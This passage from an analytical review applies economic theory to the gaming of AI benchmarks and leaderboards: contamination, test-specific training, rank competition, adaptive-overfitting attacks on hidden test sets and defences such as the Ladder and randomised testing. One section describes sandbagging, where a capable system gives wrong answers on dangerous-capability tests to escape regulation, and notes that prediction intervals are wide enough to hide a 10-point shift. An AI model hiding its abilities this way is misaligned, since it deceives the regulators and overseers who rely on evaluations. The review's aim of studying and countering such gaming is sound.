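The economic model assumes that a bad agent can at most match a good one. This is false for benchmarks, because a weak AI system that has memorised the answers can score well above a strong one that hasn't. The failure of this assumption makes little difference if readers are sophisticated. A reader who expected bad developers to overshoot would treat a very high score as a bad sign, so a bad developer would do better by using fewer resources and scoring lower. Overshooting benefits a bad developer only when readers take high scores at face value, and it misleads those readers more than matching a good system's score would.

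### When preparing for the test builds real ability

The principal in the economic model gets no direct benefit from good reports. For example, a startup that buys its own products to inflate sales does not become more viable. But AI developers often raise a score by training a system to do the kind of work the test contains, which may make the system better at that work.

Suppose a strong system's true ability is 70 and a weak one's is 50, and the weak system's developer trains it until both score 70. Let t be the share of the weak system's gain that is real. Its true ability is now 50 + 20t, and a buyer who picks at random between the two gets 60 + 10t on average. If t = 0.8, she gets 68. If t = 0.1, she gets 61. If the scores had matched true ability, she would have chosen the strong system and got 70. With no test and no training for it, she would have got 60 on average. So at t = 0.8,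 the buyer can't use the scores to tell the two systems apart, but she gets only 2 points less than she would with accurate scores, and 8 points more than she would if the test had never existed.

The theorem about precision covers the case t = 0. Ekmekci and colleagues report that their equilibrium keeps the same shape if the principal's payoff depends to some extent on the agent's action. That result describes how the two sides behave, but it doesn't establish that near-perfect precision still leaves the principal with nothing.

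When test performance is valuable, theory can even reverse the conclusion. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, model a benchmark designer who decides how much weight to give each item, knowing that a developer will direct its effort accordingly. With one item, the best weight is

v\* = xw/(x + rs),

where w is the social value of improvement on the item, x is how easily effort produces improvement, r is the developer's dislike of risk and s is the variance of the noise. If w, x and r all equal 1, cutting s from 1 to 0.25 raises the best weight from 0.5 to 0.8. The net social benefit, calculated from the same formulas, rises from 0.25 to 0.40. Precision helps here because a developer is more willing to invest when good work reliably shows up in the score.

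But the formula gives an item no weight if w is zero, however precise the item is, and Haupt and colleagues' own audit shows that w can be low. They compared a widely used set of test items with the tasks that workers say they want AI to take over or help with, and found that the items very rarely matched those tasks. They acknowledge that workers' wishes are only one measure of social value. Their theory also doesn't address which developer is better. It treats a benchmark as a way to direct investment, whereas the buyer in the economic model is trying to find out which developer to trust.

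In practice, the size of t depends on the training. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports one of the more encouraging results. It trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a programming model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 1,700 expert-built tasks using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Scores on six outside benchmarks rose by 4.7 to 20.0 points. Four of the six came out after the training data was collected, so leaked questions cannot explain those gains. But all six test programming agents, so the result shows that training carries over to similar tasks without establishing that it carries over to AI work in general.

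Gains sometimes extend beyond the material used in training. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training on mathematics, with almost no programming prompts, raised the score on the HumanEval programming test by 24.4 points. On a mathematics test, reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to around 20%, while errors of format alone were already below 2% before training, so the system had not only learned how to present its answers. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that gains in mathematics come with improvement on some other tasks and forgetting on others.

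At the other extreme, *Hidden Measurement Error* cites an analysis by Singh and colleagues in which training on Chatbot Arena data improved results on Arena-type requests by up to 112% but brought no corresponding gains on outside benchmarks. So t looks close to zero for that kind of training, and it is exactly zero for selective reporting.

Correlations between benchmarks can't settle whether scores reflect general ability or preparation for the tests. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) finds a correlation of 0.72 across 34 AI models between scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, and GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science. General ability would produce this pattern, but so would developers preparing hard for both tests. Most of the scores were also reported by the developers themselves.

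The experiments on transfer probably overstate t for a developer under pressure. Researchers who want to build a capable system choose training that generalises, whereas a developer who wants points will choose whatever raises the score with the least effort, which depends on what the evaluator has published. Practising the skill may be the best option if the questions are secret, but if the questions and answers are public, memorising them is easier and teaches almost nothing. Publishing test content can therefore lower t as well as c, which makes it more dangerous than its effect on c alone would suggest.

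Evaluators can also design tests that make t high. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) scores software review tools by whether working programmers act on their suggestions, across many independent projects. This is hard to fake, and the most sophisticated way to game the benchmark is to build a tool whose suggestions programmers want to follow. Some room for gaming remains, because in the benchmark's own check, the correlation between whether programmers act on a suggestion and whether it is actually valuable was 0.688.

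So this assumption fails for much benchmark-specific training, which weakens the case against precision more than any other departure from the economic model does. It does not reduce concerns about contamination or selective reporting.

### Readers, rivals and timing

In the economic model, the principal correctly accounts for manipulation, but a real buyer rarely knows what any developer did to prepare for a benchmark. A buyer who trusts the scores without adjusting for manipulation can end up worse off than with no scores, which never happens in the economic model.

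In the plotted case, the principal starts out 70% sure that the developer is bad, so ignoring the reports is worth 0.32 to her. If she instead takes near-perfect reports at face value, a bad developer that manipulates fully looks exactly like a good one. She becomes convinced that it is good and stays forever, and her payoff is zero. The failure of this assumption therefore leaves her worse off than ignoring the reports would, and more precise reports add to the damage by making her more confident in a false conclusion.

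A careful reader might rely on benchmark scores even less than correct discounting implies. Frankel and Kartik (2022), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study data that become less informative the more strongly decisions depend on them. They show that a decision-maker should commit to relying on such data less than would seem best once she sees them, because this reduces the incentive to manipulate and makes her decisions more accurate. The practitioners interviewed by Hardy and colleagues may be doing something similar, since they did not consider a high score enough to justify deployment. The commitment is hard to keep because a buyer looking at an impressive score will be tempted to use it fully.

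The AI market also has many buyers and developers, while the economic model has one of each. A larger audience raises u, which lowers the threshold and makes the bad outcome more likely. But different buyers switch at different points, so a developer's reward doesn't depend on a single cutoff. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an advantage of one standard deviation in measured capability multiplies a version's share of usage by about fifteen. The reward therefore rises steeply, though not all at once, and is still far from the linear reward under which Si and Zhou find that precision never hurts. The estimate uses benchmark scores to measure capability, so it cannot separate buyers' response to scores from their response to quality. Competition between developers also creates incentives that a model with one developer cannot represent.

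The model assumes continuous observation to simplify the mathematics, and the results depend little on it. Benchmark results arrive only when developers release new versions. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the developers of four leading versions each released between seven and nineteen successors while the older version was still on sale. A developer whose reputation is falling can't raise the score of a version it has already released, so it has to wait for the next release to try to rescue its reputation. Ekmekci and Maestri had already obtained the main result about very patient players in a model with separate time periods. Si and Zhou's result on precision, which comes from a one-off test, is in the same direction as the model's. The failure of this assumption therefore affects the timing of manipulation more than whether it happens.

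### When a low score is the goal

A developer gains by deliberately scoring low on a test of dangerous abilities if a high score would lead a regulator to restrict its system. Haupt and colleagues list this behaviour, known as sandbagging, among the ways developers distort rankings. The economic model still applies if "bad" means dangerous and manipulation means hiding ability, but both c and t change for the worse. The value of c may be very small, because a capable system can give wrong answers with little or no extra training, and t is zero, because failing a test on purpose builds no useful ability.

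A reader can look for sandbagging by comparing a system's results across tests. The economic model doesn't allow this because it has only a single stream of reports. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) summarises each AI model's ability as a single number and uses it to predict the model's scores on 38 benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, the predictions explain 81% of the variation on average. A system would deserve a closer look if it did far worse on hazardous chemistry than its other results predict, or suspiciously well on a single famous test. But such predictions have wide margins of error. When Amin predicts a GPQA Diamond score from a SWE-bench score, the 95% interval extends 16.2 points either side of the prediction, so a developer could move a typical result by 10 points in either direction without making it stand out.

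## Theory of published scores: larger audiences and competition for rank

Ekmekci and colleagues' theorem is about precision, so it doesn't predict what happens when an evaluator who used to give a score privately to one buyer posts it on a public leaderboard. Two other bodies of theory are more relevant. One concerns audience size, which affects how much a developer gains from gaming a score. The other concerns competition for rank, where the value of an extra point depends on how close the rivals are.

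### What existing readers lose when the audience grows

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, study people who differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability, which determines how easily they can do more than that. On a benchmark, the natural action is the score a developer's model would get without special preparation. Gaming ability covers the developer's skill at preparing for tests and, as Frankel and Kartik note in later slides, its willingness to cheat.

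The second difference, in gaming ability, makes scores less informative because a high score can come from a strong model or from skilful gaming, and the reader can't tell which. If developers differed only in ability, and more able ones could reach high scores more easily, each level of ability would lead to its own score. A reader could then infer ability from the score, however much everyone gamed the benchmark.

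The main result is that higher stakes make scores reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural actions. The paper concludes that showing people's actions to additional observers can therefore leave existing observers less well informed.

A linear version makes the size of the effect easier to see. Let θ be a model's ability and g its developer's gaming ability. Suppose that adding a points to the score costs the developer a²/(2g), that readers raise their estimate of θ by β for each extra point, and that the developer gains s whenever their estimate rises by one. An extra point then brings the developer sβ and costs it a/g, so it stops at a = sβg, and

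score = θ + sβg.

Let θ have a variance of 1 and g a variance of 0.25, with no correlation between them. The average amount of gaming doesn't matter, because readers can subtract it. The best weight for readers is the covariance of score and ability divided by the variance of the score, which gives

β(1 + 0.25s²β²) = 1.

The squared correlation between score and ability, which measures informativeness here, also equals β. The table solves the equation for several levels of stakes.

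| Stakes, s | Informativeness | Extra points for a developer one standard deviation better at gaming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 1.38 |

At s = 4, gaming spreads the scores out as much as ability does. The damage grows fairly slowly after that because readers trust the score less, which makes it less worth gaming. Doubling the stakes never removes more than about 37% of the remaining informativeness.

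Suppose each reader is worth 1 to the developer, so that s is the number of readers. If one buyer gets the score privately, its informativeness to that buyer is 0.85. If the evaluator publishes it and three similar buyers start reading, its informativeness to each of the four is 0.50. The original buyer loses 0.35, but the three new readers, who had no score before, gain 0.50 each. Total informativeness across readers rises from 0.85 to 2, and in this example it keeps rising however large the audience becomes.

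So publication makes each score less informative but still leaves readers as a group better informed. In this case, it does net harm only if the original reader's decisions matter more than about 4.3 times as much as the newcomers'. That is plausible if she is a regulator deciding whether a system is safe to release and the newcomers are choosing a coding assistant, but less so if they are all ordinary customers.

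The result also depends heavily on how gaming skill correlates with ability. At s = 4, informativeness is 0.50 when the two are unrelated, 0.75 when their correlation is +0.5, and 0.25 when it is −0.5. With a positive correlation, strong models gain most from gaming and so stay ahead. Large developers probably have both better models and more staff to prepare for tests, which suggests a positive correlation. But a developer with a mediocre model may also be the most willing to game the test, and the true correlation is difficult to measure because gaming is hidden.

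More precise scores, by contrast, do no harm in this setting. The scores in the table contain no noise, and informativeness at s = 4 is 0.50. If each score had random error with a variance of 1, informativeness would be 0.39. Removing that error would raise it to 0.63 if developers did not respond by gaming more, so their response offsets about half of the gain. This agrees with Si and Zhou's finding that precision never hurts when rewards rise linearly with reputation.

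### Trusting the score less than it deserves

A reader with enough influence can limit the damage by committing to underweight the score. In their later paper, Frankel and Kartik solve a case equivalent to s = 2 in the table. Readers who respond to the score in the ordinary way give it a weight of 0.68. If a single reader instead commits to a weight of 0.59, developers game less and informativeness rises to 0.74. Her average squared error falls from about 0.32 to 0.29.

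This works because 0.68 is already the best weight for the scores she would otherwise get. A small reduction from that weight makes her almost no worse off, while the fall in gaming helps her straight away. But once developers have responded, the best weight for the scores is 0.74, and she has to keep using 0.59.

A 9% reduction in error is modest, but the reduction can be much larger when weak developers are the best at gaming the benchmark. In an extreme case that Frankel and Kartik construct, ordinary use of the data is almost worthless and commitment makes it almost perfect. Commitment stops being useful, however, if gaming skill is itself a large part of what the reader wants to know. For example, a company that plans to have a supplier adapt a model to a narrow task might reasonably care how well that supplier prepares models for narrow tasks.

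The bigger difficulty is that most readers have too little influence on developers. If one customer among thousands underweights the score, she makes a worse choice for herself without reducing how much developers game the benchmark. Frankel and Kartik make the same point about banks using credit scores and colleges using admissions tests, and suggest that more competition between colleges would make admissions less accurate. A government that buys for all its departments, or a marketplace that ranks models for its users, might be able to commit to underweighting the score.

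*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) instead has an intermediary combine several measurements into one score. The intermediary shares the readers' interests and can commit to the weights on the measurements, but can't control what readers do with the result. A leaderboard that averages many benchmarks is in roughly this position, and could give less weight to those that developers find easiest to game. This wouldn't work with a single benchmark, because readers could undo any rescaling.

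### Competing for a place

In the linear example, each extra point is worth the same. On leaderboards, developers' rewards often depend on rank, and a lead of a tenth of a point can bring the same first place as a lead of ten points. Chen and colleagues analyse a game in which only rank matters.

Each developer in the game has a model of fixed ability. The developers know one another's abilities, but the leaderboard's designer doesn't. She announces how the evaluation will work, and the developers then simultaneously choose how much benchmark-specific training to do. Each receives a reward based on its rank and pays for its training.

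Chen and colleagues assume that extra training never gets cheaper as a developer does more of it. They also assume that a more capable model scores higher with the same amount of training, and that training helps less and less as the score approaches a ceiling. Finally, they assume that a more capable model needs less training to reach a given score, by a margin that doesn't shrink at higher scores. They checked the assumptions about scores by training five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on nine benchmarks, using size as a stand-in for capability.

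A stable outcome, or pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, is a set of training levels at which no developer would gain by changing only its own. Chen and colleagues prove that any stable outcome ranks the models correctly. Suppose a weak model ranked above a strong one in a stable outcome. The weak model's developer must think the higher rank justifies the cost of keeping it. But the strong model's developer could reach the same score for less than the weak model's developer would save by dropping back. The strong model's developer would therefore train more and overtake, so the outcome could not have been stable.

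They also prove that no developer does any extra training in a stable outcome. The developer in last place gains nothing from extra training, so it stops. The developer just above can then stop too, because its model is better and stays ahead without extra training. The same reasoning applies to each higher-ranked developer in turn.

A stable outcome exists only if, for every two developers next to each other in the ranking, overtaking costs at least as much as the higher place would add. Suppose first place is worth 10 more than second, and the weaker of two developers can reach it at a cost of 1. It overtakes, the stronger one responds, and they keep outspending each other until holding first place would cost one of them more than 10. That developer stops training. The other then has no reason to maintain a large lead, so it cuts back, and overtaking becomes cheap again.

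Chen and colleagues describe the result about correct order as reassuring, but it applies only where nobody is gaming. If developers are training hard for a benchmark, then on these assumptions they are not in a stable outcome, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the ranking is correct. They might settle into choosing their effort at random, which the proof doesn't cover. With two developers, the weaker one would then have to come first some of the time. If it never did, it wouldn't train, so the stronger one wouldn't either, and the weaker one could then overtake it with little effort.

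Publishing a ranking matters in this game because it makes higher places worth more. The harm starts only past a threshold, unlike in the linear example, where every new reader makes the score slightly less informative. If overtaking still takes more effort than a place is worth after a private ranking becomes public, nothing changes. Once a single place is worth more than the effort of taking it, the game no longer has a stable outcome.

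The pressure also depends on how rewards are spread across ranks. It is greatest at the top if only the winner gains, and around tenth place if the first ten gain equally. Rewards that decline gently from place to place create little pressure anywhere. The benchmark's designer can't choose these rewards, because customers and the press decide how much attention each place gets.

Overtaking is easiest when scores are close together. Chen and colleagues expect close scores both on saturated benchmarks and on very hard new ones, where every model does badly.

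### Giving every model the same preparation

The designer can make overtaking require more effort through tune-before-test, which means training every submitted model on the same benchmark-specific data before testing it. Earlier work proposed this to correct rankings after the fact and found that it made rankings agree better across benchmarks. Chen and colleagues study what happens if the designer announces it in advance.

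When developers all train for the same benchmark, one that has prepared more than its rivals has less of an advantage. The training also moves every model closer to the highest score it can reach, so each further point takes more work.

The main illustration uses Winogrande, a test of whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Chen and colleagues trained the five Qwen2.5 models for up to 3,000 steps of eight examples each, fitted a curve to each model's accuracy, and calculated how much extra training a model would need to overtake the one ranked above it. With no shared training beforehand, one model would have needed only 18 extra steps, but after all five had trained for 3,000 steps, even the easiest change in rank would have taken 384,668 more.

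The second figure is only a rough estimate, because it extrapolates to more than a hundred times the amount of training in the experiment. The models also came from one family, and each was at least twice as large as the one below. Rival developers' best models are often much closer in ability, and their developers have prepared them differently. Still, the curves flatten so strongly that the training needed to overtake another model would rise steeply even if the extrapolation were badly wrong.

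Much less common training might be enough. If a higher place were worth as much as 1,000 steps of training, Chen and colleagues estimate that about four common steps would deter overtaking in the pair of models that is hardest to keep in order. The estimate ignores a constant factor, so it is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. The common training needed for that pair grows roughly with the cube root of the prize. If publicity made a higher place eight times as valuable, the designer would need about twice as much common training for that pair, but eight times as much for two models that benefit equally from training.

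Tune-before-test is designed for benchmark-specific training and would probably do little about contamination. The proof assumes that a model's ability limits its score, and memorised answers remove that limit. Giving practice questions to competing models that had not seen the answers would not offset the advantage of memorisation.

It is also expensive, since the evaluator has to train every model. Many influential benchmarks supply only test questions, so somebody would have to write suitable training data. A company that sells access to its model without releasing the weights would have to let the evaluator train it. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the final score partly measures how well a model adapts during the evaluation, which may not be what readers want to know.

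The theory also leaves out noise, which Chen and colleagues list as a subject for future work. Noise changes the incentives because a small advantage no longer guarantees the higher rank. Suppose two models are equally able and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. One extra point raises a developer's chance of coming first by about 9 percentage points. If the standard deviation is only 1 point, the gain is about 26 percentage points.

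But if one model is really 5 points better than the other, an extra point raises the weaker model's chance of ranking higher by about 5 percentage points on the noisier test and only 0.2 percentage points on the more precise one. So when the goal is rank, a more precise test gives close rivals more reason to game it and those far behind less.

### When developers compete by improving

In Chen and colleagues' game, ability is fixed, so developers can only prepare for the test. Raman and colleagues instead assume that all of a developer's spending goes into real ability. Each developer divides its investment among abilities such as mathematics and programming, and its payoff is its average chance of beating each rival in a head-to-head comparison, minus the cost of the investment. A small improvement wins a few more comparisons rather than moving the developer up a whole place in the ranking,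 so the payoff has no jumps, and a stable outcome exists if the returns to investment diminish fast enough.

No score in this game can mislead anyone, and the question is what developers choose to build. If they are all equally good at everything, they can end up with models with the same strengths and weaknesses, but they may specialise if each has its own advantage. In one example with two developers and two abilities, each developer is four times as productive in a different ability and invests only in that one.

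The leaderboard's weights can also lead very different developers to build similar mixes of abilities. In another example, one ability gets 65% of the weight, and the two developers end up with almost identical proportions of the two abilities even though they turn investment into ability in quite different ways. A public ranking can therefore narrow what the industry builds even when every score on it is accurate. Raman and colleagues suggest that without a common evaluation, developers might face more varied incentives and specialise more.

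Their data from LM Arena show little sign of such narrowing. They compared developers' best models in eight categories, after adjusting for overall strength and category difficulty. The profiles were about as similar as expected by chance, although some developers formed clusters. Google's and Meta's models, for example, were relatively strong in creative writing and relatively weak in programming and mathematics. Of 104 developer-category combinations, 29 stayed above or below expectation in every quarter. Overall specialisation did decline later in the period.

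Overall performance converged much more clearly. The gap between first and tenth place narrowed, as described earlier, and the gap between the leader and the 20th-ranked model shrank by 61% between July 2024 and September 2026. The gap to the 50th shrank by 66%. The number of developers within 100 rating points of the leader grew 2.4 times. Usage on the marketplace OpenRouter also became less concentrated. The effective number of developers there, a measure that counts large suppliers more heavily, grew 2.7 times between January 2025 and August 2026.

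Raman and colleagues do not claim that leaderboards caused any of this, and some of the convergence could be gaming, including selective reporting.

Even if the convergence is all real, it makes the ranking easier to disturb. In the linear example, halving the spread of ability at s = 4 lowers informativeness from 0.50 to 0.34, because differences in ability are now smaller relative to the same amount of gaming. Convergence also brings neighbouring models closer, which makes overtaking easiest in Chen and colleagues' game. But buyers lose less by picking the wrong model, because it is nearly as good as the right one. In the same example, the average squared error falls from 0.50 to 0.16.

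### How much of a benchmark a developer has to game

The effort needed to overtake a higher-ranked model depends partly on how a leaderboard combines its tasks. Gordienko and colleagues treat each task as a voter who ranks the models. Training a model on a task is then like bribing a voter to move one candidate to the top of their ranking without reordering the others, which voting theorists call shift bribery.

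Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average score on ten tasks. The leader averages 80 and a challenger averages 72, so the challenger is 80 points behind in total. If it scores 55 on each of its two worst tasks, training on those two until it scores 100 gains 90 points and puts it first, even though it hasn't improved on the other eight. The size of a gain matters less if the leaderboard instead ranks models by mean win rate, which is based on how often a model matches or beats the others on each task. A challenger that already beats most models on a task would raise its win rate only a little by going from 55 to 100.

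The table gives results for two test suites. MMLU covers 57 academic subjects, with results for 22 models. BIG-Bench Hard is the suite of 24 tasks mentioned earlier. Under pairwise majority, a model comes first if it does at least as well as each rival on at least half of the tasks.

| Ranking rule | MMLU: median subjects needed | MMLU: models needing 5 or fewer | BIG-Bench Hard: median tasks needed | BIG-Bench Hard: models needing 5 or fewer |
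|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 14% | 13 | 0.98% |
| Median score | 23 | 9% | 12 | 1.04% |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 5% | 12 | 0.33% |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 5% | 22 | 0.49% |

Mean win rate is by far the hardest rule to game for a typical model. But a typical model is far from first place, and developers whose models are close to it are the most tempted to game. For models that need five tasks or fewer to reach first place, mean win rate is no harder to game than pairwise majority. The difference between the two rules could be chance because the numbers are small: on MMLU, 14% is only three models.

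Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This gives little protection in practice, because they found exact answers for both suites with standard software. They assume that training on some tasks never lowers a model's score on the rest, so real developers would probably have to train on more tasks than the table shows.

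With mean win rate, however, adding or removing a third model can change the order of two others. Developers choose which models to submit, so this might give them another way to manipulate the ranking. HELM, the Stanford evaluation project whose MMLU results appear in the table, used mean win rate at first but switched to average scores for a newer leaderboard in 2025, partly because mean win rate depends on which other models are included.

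The rules also differ in how much a developer has to know about its rivals. Under mean win rate, a developer needs every competitor's score on every task to find the smallest set of tasks to train on, and a leaderboard with detailed public results provides those scores. Under an average, it needs only its own results and the leader's total, and can train on the tasks where its model has the most room to improve.

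## Theory and simulation of hidden tests and limited feedback

Even if an evaluator keeps every question and answer secret, the scores she publishes can reveal information about the answers. A developer learns a little from each scored submission, and one that submits often enough can raise its score without improving its model. The questions can also leak directly, because a developer can log the prompts an evaluator sends to its model, as Truong and colleagues point out in their paper on private benchmarks.

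*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine-learning competitions that requires no knowledge of the subject. In competitions like those on Kaggle, teams submit lists of answers, and a public leaderboard shows how well each list matches a hidden key. Suppose the key contains 10,000 yes-or-no answers and a team submits many lists of random answers. Each list gets about 50% right, give or take half a percentage point. The team discards the lists that scored below 50%. The remaining lists match the key on about 50.4% of items on average, and the team combines these small advantages by taking the majority answer to each item. The combined list would score about 52% after 100 random submissions and about 61% after 2,500, but it would still get only 50% on new questions.

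With k submissions and n items, the worst-case inflation is of order √(k/n). Blum and Hardt tried the attack on a simulated leaderboard that used 4,000 answers for public scores and held back another 8,000. The public score kept improving with more submissions, while the score on the held-back answers stayed at chance.

Rounding the scores helps only if it is coarse. The attack works as long as published scores are accurate to within about 1/√n for n items, which is one percentage point for 10,000 items. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which is too fine to prevent the attack. Exact scores can therefore do harm by revealing more about the answers, which is unrelated to Ekmekci and colleagues' theorem.

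Developers of language models usually can't submit lists of answers, because the evaluator runs the model on questions they never see. But a team that tries many changes to its training and keeps whichever ones raise its score on the hidden test is doing something similar, perhaps without realising it. Some of those changes will have helped only on the particular questions in that test.

### Publishing only clear improvements

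Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when it beats the developer's previous best by more than a set step. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score. Suppose the step is 1 point and the developer's best published score is 70. Submissions that score 70.6 and 40 both get the response "70". A submission that scores 71.3 gets "71", because the Ladder also rounds scores to the nearest step. The random-answer attack fails because the team can no longer tell which of its lists scored slightly above chance and which slightly below.

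With a 1-point step, a score between 0 and 100 can improve only about 100 times, however many submissions the developer makes. A short list of which submissions improved the score, and what they scored, therefore contains all the feedback the developer received. The number of possible lists is limited, so the feedback could have led the developer to build only a limited number of models. A test of moderate size can score all of them accurately. A smaller step reports smaller improvements but reveals more about the test. With the best choice of step, the error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples.

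The table shows these formulas for 10,000 items, leaving out the unknown constants, so the growth within each column is meaningful but comparisons between columns are not.

| Submissions | Ordinary leaderboard, √(k/n) | Ladder, (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) | Lower limit for any rule, √(log(k)/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 2,500 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Going from 100 to 2,500 submissions multiplies the first figure by five but raises the Ladder's by only about 7%. Blum and Hardt prove that no rule can beat the limit in the last column, even if the developer chooses all its submissions in advance and ignores the feedback. The limit comes from chance differences between submissions, which also inflate the top score among 27 equally good versions. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) gets closer to the limit with a randomised Ladder, whose error shrinks as n^(−0.4) instead of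 n^(−1/3). For 10,000 items, again ignoring constants, that is 0.025 instead of 0.046.

The Ladder withholds information from readers too, since it does not report real improvements smaller than the step. It also depends on the evaluator knowing who is submitting. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A developer with ten accounts could therefore force the evaluator to write a test ten times as long.

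The √(k/n) formula describes what a determined attacker can achieve, and ordinary competitors may do far less damage. Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a 200-team Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality. Little overfitting had occurred, and the Ladder produced almost the same rankings as Kaggle had. Only two of the nine runners-up on the public leaderboard differed from the leader by more than chance could explain. Blum and Hardt suggest that a team is already following the Ladder if it uses the leaderboard only to check whether its latest version clearly beats its previous best.

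### Tests that developers can't predict

The Ladder protects the answers to particular items but doesn't prevent benchmark-specific training. In *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), Truong, Wang and colleagues ask how an evaluator can reward abilities that her test doesn't cover.

In their setup, users care about a large set of tasks, some more than others. The evaluator knows only some of these tasks, and the developer may know others, for instance from its own private tests. The evaluator announces how she will choose tasks and calculate the score. The developer then picks the model it expects to score highest, and the evaluator tests it.

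Suppose users need programming, law and medicine equally, and the evaluator publishes a fixed test of programming and law. A developer with a limited training budget has no reason to spend any of it on medicine. Truong and colleagues prove that for any fixed, published test that leaves something out, there are some user needs for which the developer builds the wrong model. They do this by constructing an omitted task important enough to change which model is best. The proof doesn't show that every published test fails, since leaving medicine out would do no harm if training for programming and law happened to improve the model's performance in medicine just as much.

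Under the proposed alternative, the evaluator keeps her tasks secret and draws one at random after the developer has chosen its model. The developer has to guess what she might ask. If it thinks there is a one-in-three chance of a medical task, it will train as though medicine were a third of the test, even if the evaluator has no medical tasks. She can therefore give the developer a reason to improve abilities she has no way to measure.

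This works only if the developer's guesses resemble what users need. The loss to users is at most 4B × TV, where B is the largest amount by which two models can differ on any one task, and TV is the total variation distance between users' needs and the developer's beliefs about the test (half the sum of the absolute differences between the two). If the developer expects programming with a probability of 50%, law with 40% and medicine with 10%, TV is about 0.23, and the theorem guarantees only that the loss is at most about 0.93B. The loss can never exceed B anyway, so the guarantee is of little use unless the developer's beliefs are nearly right. A developer that correctly guesses that the evaluator has no medical tasks will ignore medicine. Random testing also can't reward abilities that neither the developer nor the evaluator has thought of.

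This argument is hard to reconcile with Truong and colleagues' proposal, in their paper on private benchmarks, to keep a test's content private but publish its design. A developer could use a full account of what a test measures to work out which abilities the evaluator has left out. An evaluator who wants the benefit of random testing would have to describe her aims broadly enough to leave the developer unsure about what she can test.

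### What repeated rounds give away

A score based on one random task is too noisy for most readers. If a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 20 points with one task, about 6 with ten, and 2 with a hundred. But every task the evaluator reveals helps the developer work out what she tests.

Truong and colleagues show that the resulting loss is at most 4Bm/(m + |F|), where m is the number of tasks shown so far and |F| is the number of tasks that exist. The developer gives a weight of m/(m + |F|) to the tasks it has seen and the rest to its original beliefs, which the theorem assumes were correct. With 200 tasks and 10 shown per round, the developer has seen 50 after five rounds, and the weight is 50/250, or one fifth. After 20 rounds it is 200/400, or one half. If none of the tasks shown were medical, the developer then gives medicine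 half as much weight as it did at first.

The bound is a better description of how quickly the developer learns than of how much users lose. From the seventh round on, it exceeds B, so it rules nothing out. The proof also treats the developer's original beliefs as if they rested on |F| observations, and a less confident developer would change its mind faster. But users would lose little if the evaluator's tasks were representative of what users need, because the developer would then learn what users want by learning about the test.

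The evaluator can respond by correcting the test. In the model, she discovers a neglected area before each round and shifts a share ρ of the test's weight towards it. She is more likely to notice larger gaps. If ρ is 10%, about 12% of the original bias remains after 20 rounds, plus some error because her corrections are imprecise. Users are protected early on because the developer hasn't yet learned how the test is biased, and later because most of the bias it could exploit has gone.

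Writing new questions of the same kind doesn't have this effect, because the developer has already learned which kinds to expect. The evaluator has to find out what her test is missing, and Truong and colleagues suggest using incident reports from users and audits of the test's coverage. This could be slow in practice. They note that HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year.

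They also derive a formula for how many tasks to show in each round. With 200 tasks, ρ at 10% and a standard deviation of 20 points, the formula gives about one. A score based on so few tasks would be far too noisy to rank similar models. The number is this low because the formula gives equal weight to the squared error of the score and the loss from misdirected training, but a buyer who needs a ranking would care much more about the error.

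Truong and colleagues tested these ideas in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They used the results of 48 AI systems on 13,542 questions to estimate eight underlying skills, and built a pool of 400 tasks that require them in different proportions. The simulated evaluator knew about only four of the skills, which left 90 usable tasks. The simulated developer had a fixed budget, so improving one skill meant neglecting another.

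Publishing more of the 90 tasks didn't help users much, because none of the tasks rewarded the other four skills. With random testing, the outcome came close to the best possible when the developer knew about nearly all the skills and had enough tasks of its own to train on. Over 200 rounds without correction, the loss to users grew, and grew faster when the evaluator showed more tasks. With correction, the loss rose at first and then fell. The worst results came from showing many tasks and rarely updating the test, which Truong and colleagues say is what many benchmarks do by default.

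This experiment uses real data for the skills but not for the developer's behaviour. The fixed budget is especially important because it guarantees that preparing for a narrow test harms everything else. If a developer can improve many skills at once, as the strong correlations between real benchmarks might suggest, an incomplete public test harms users less.

### Secret weights

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole subject if they couldn't know which part the examiners would choose. In *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) work out when his argument holds, using a model in which an employer pays a worker for two tasks.

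The employer wants the worker to do two tasks, but he finds one easier than the other, and only he knows which. She can't balance his effort by paying more for the harder task, because she doesn't know which one that is. If she offers two contracts and lets him choose, he will pick the one that pays more for his easier task and do only that task. Ederer and colleagues prove that if pay rises linearly with performance, no menu of open contracts gets both kinds of worker to do both tasks.

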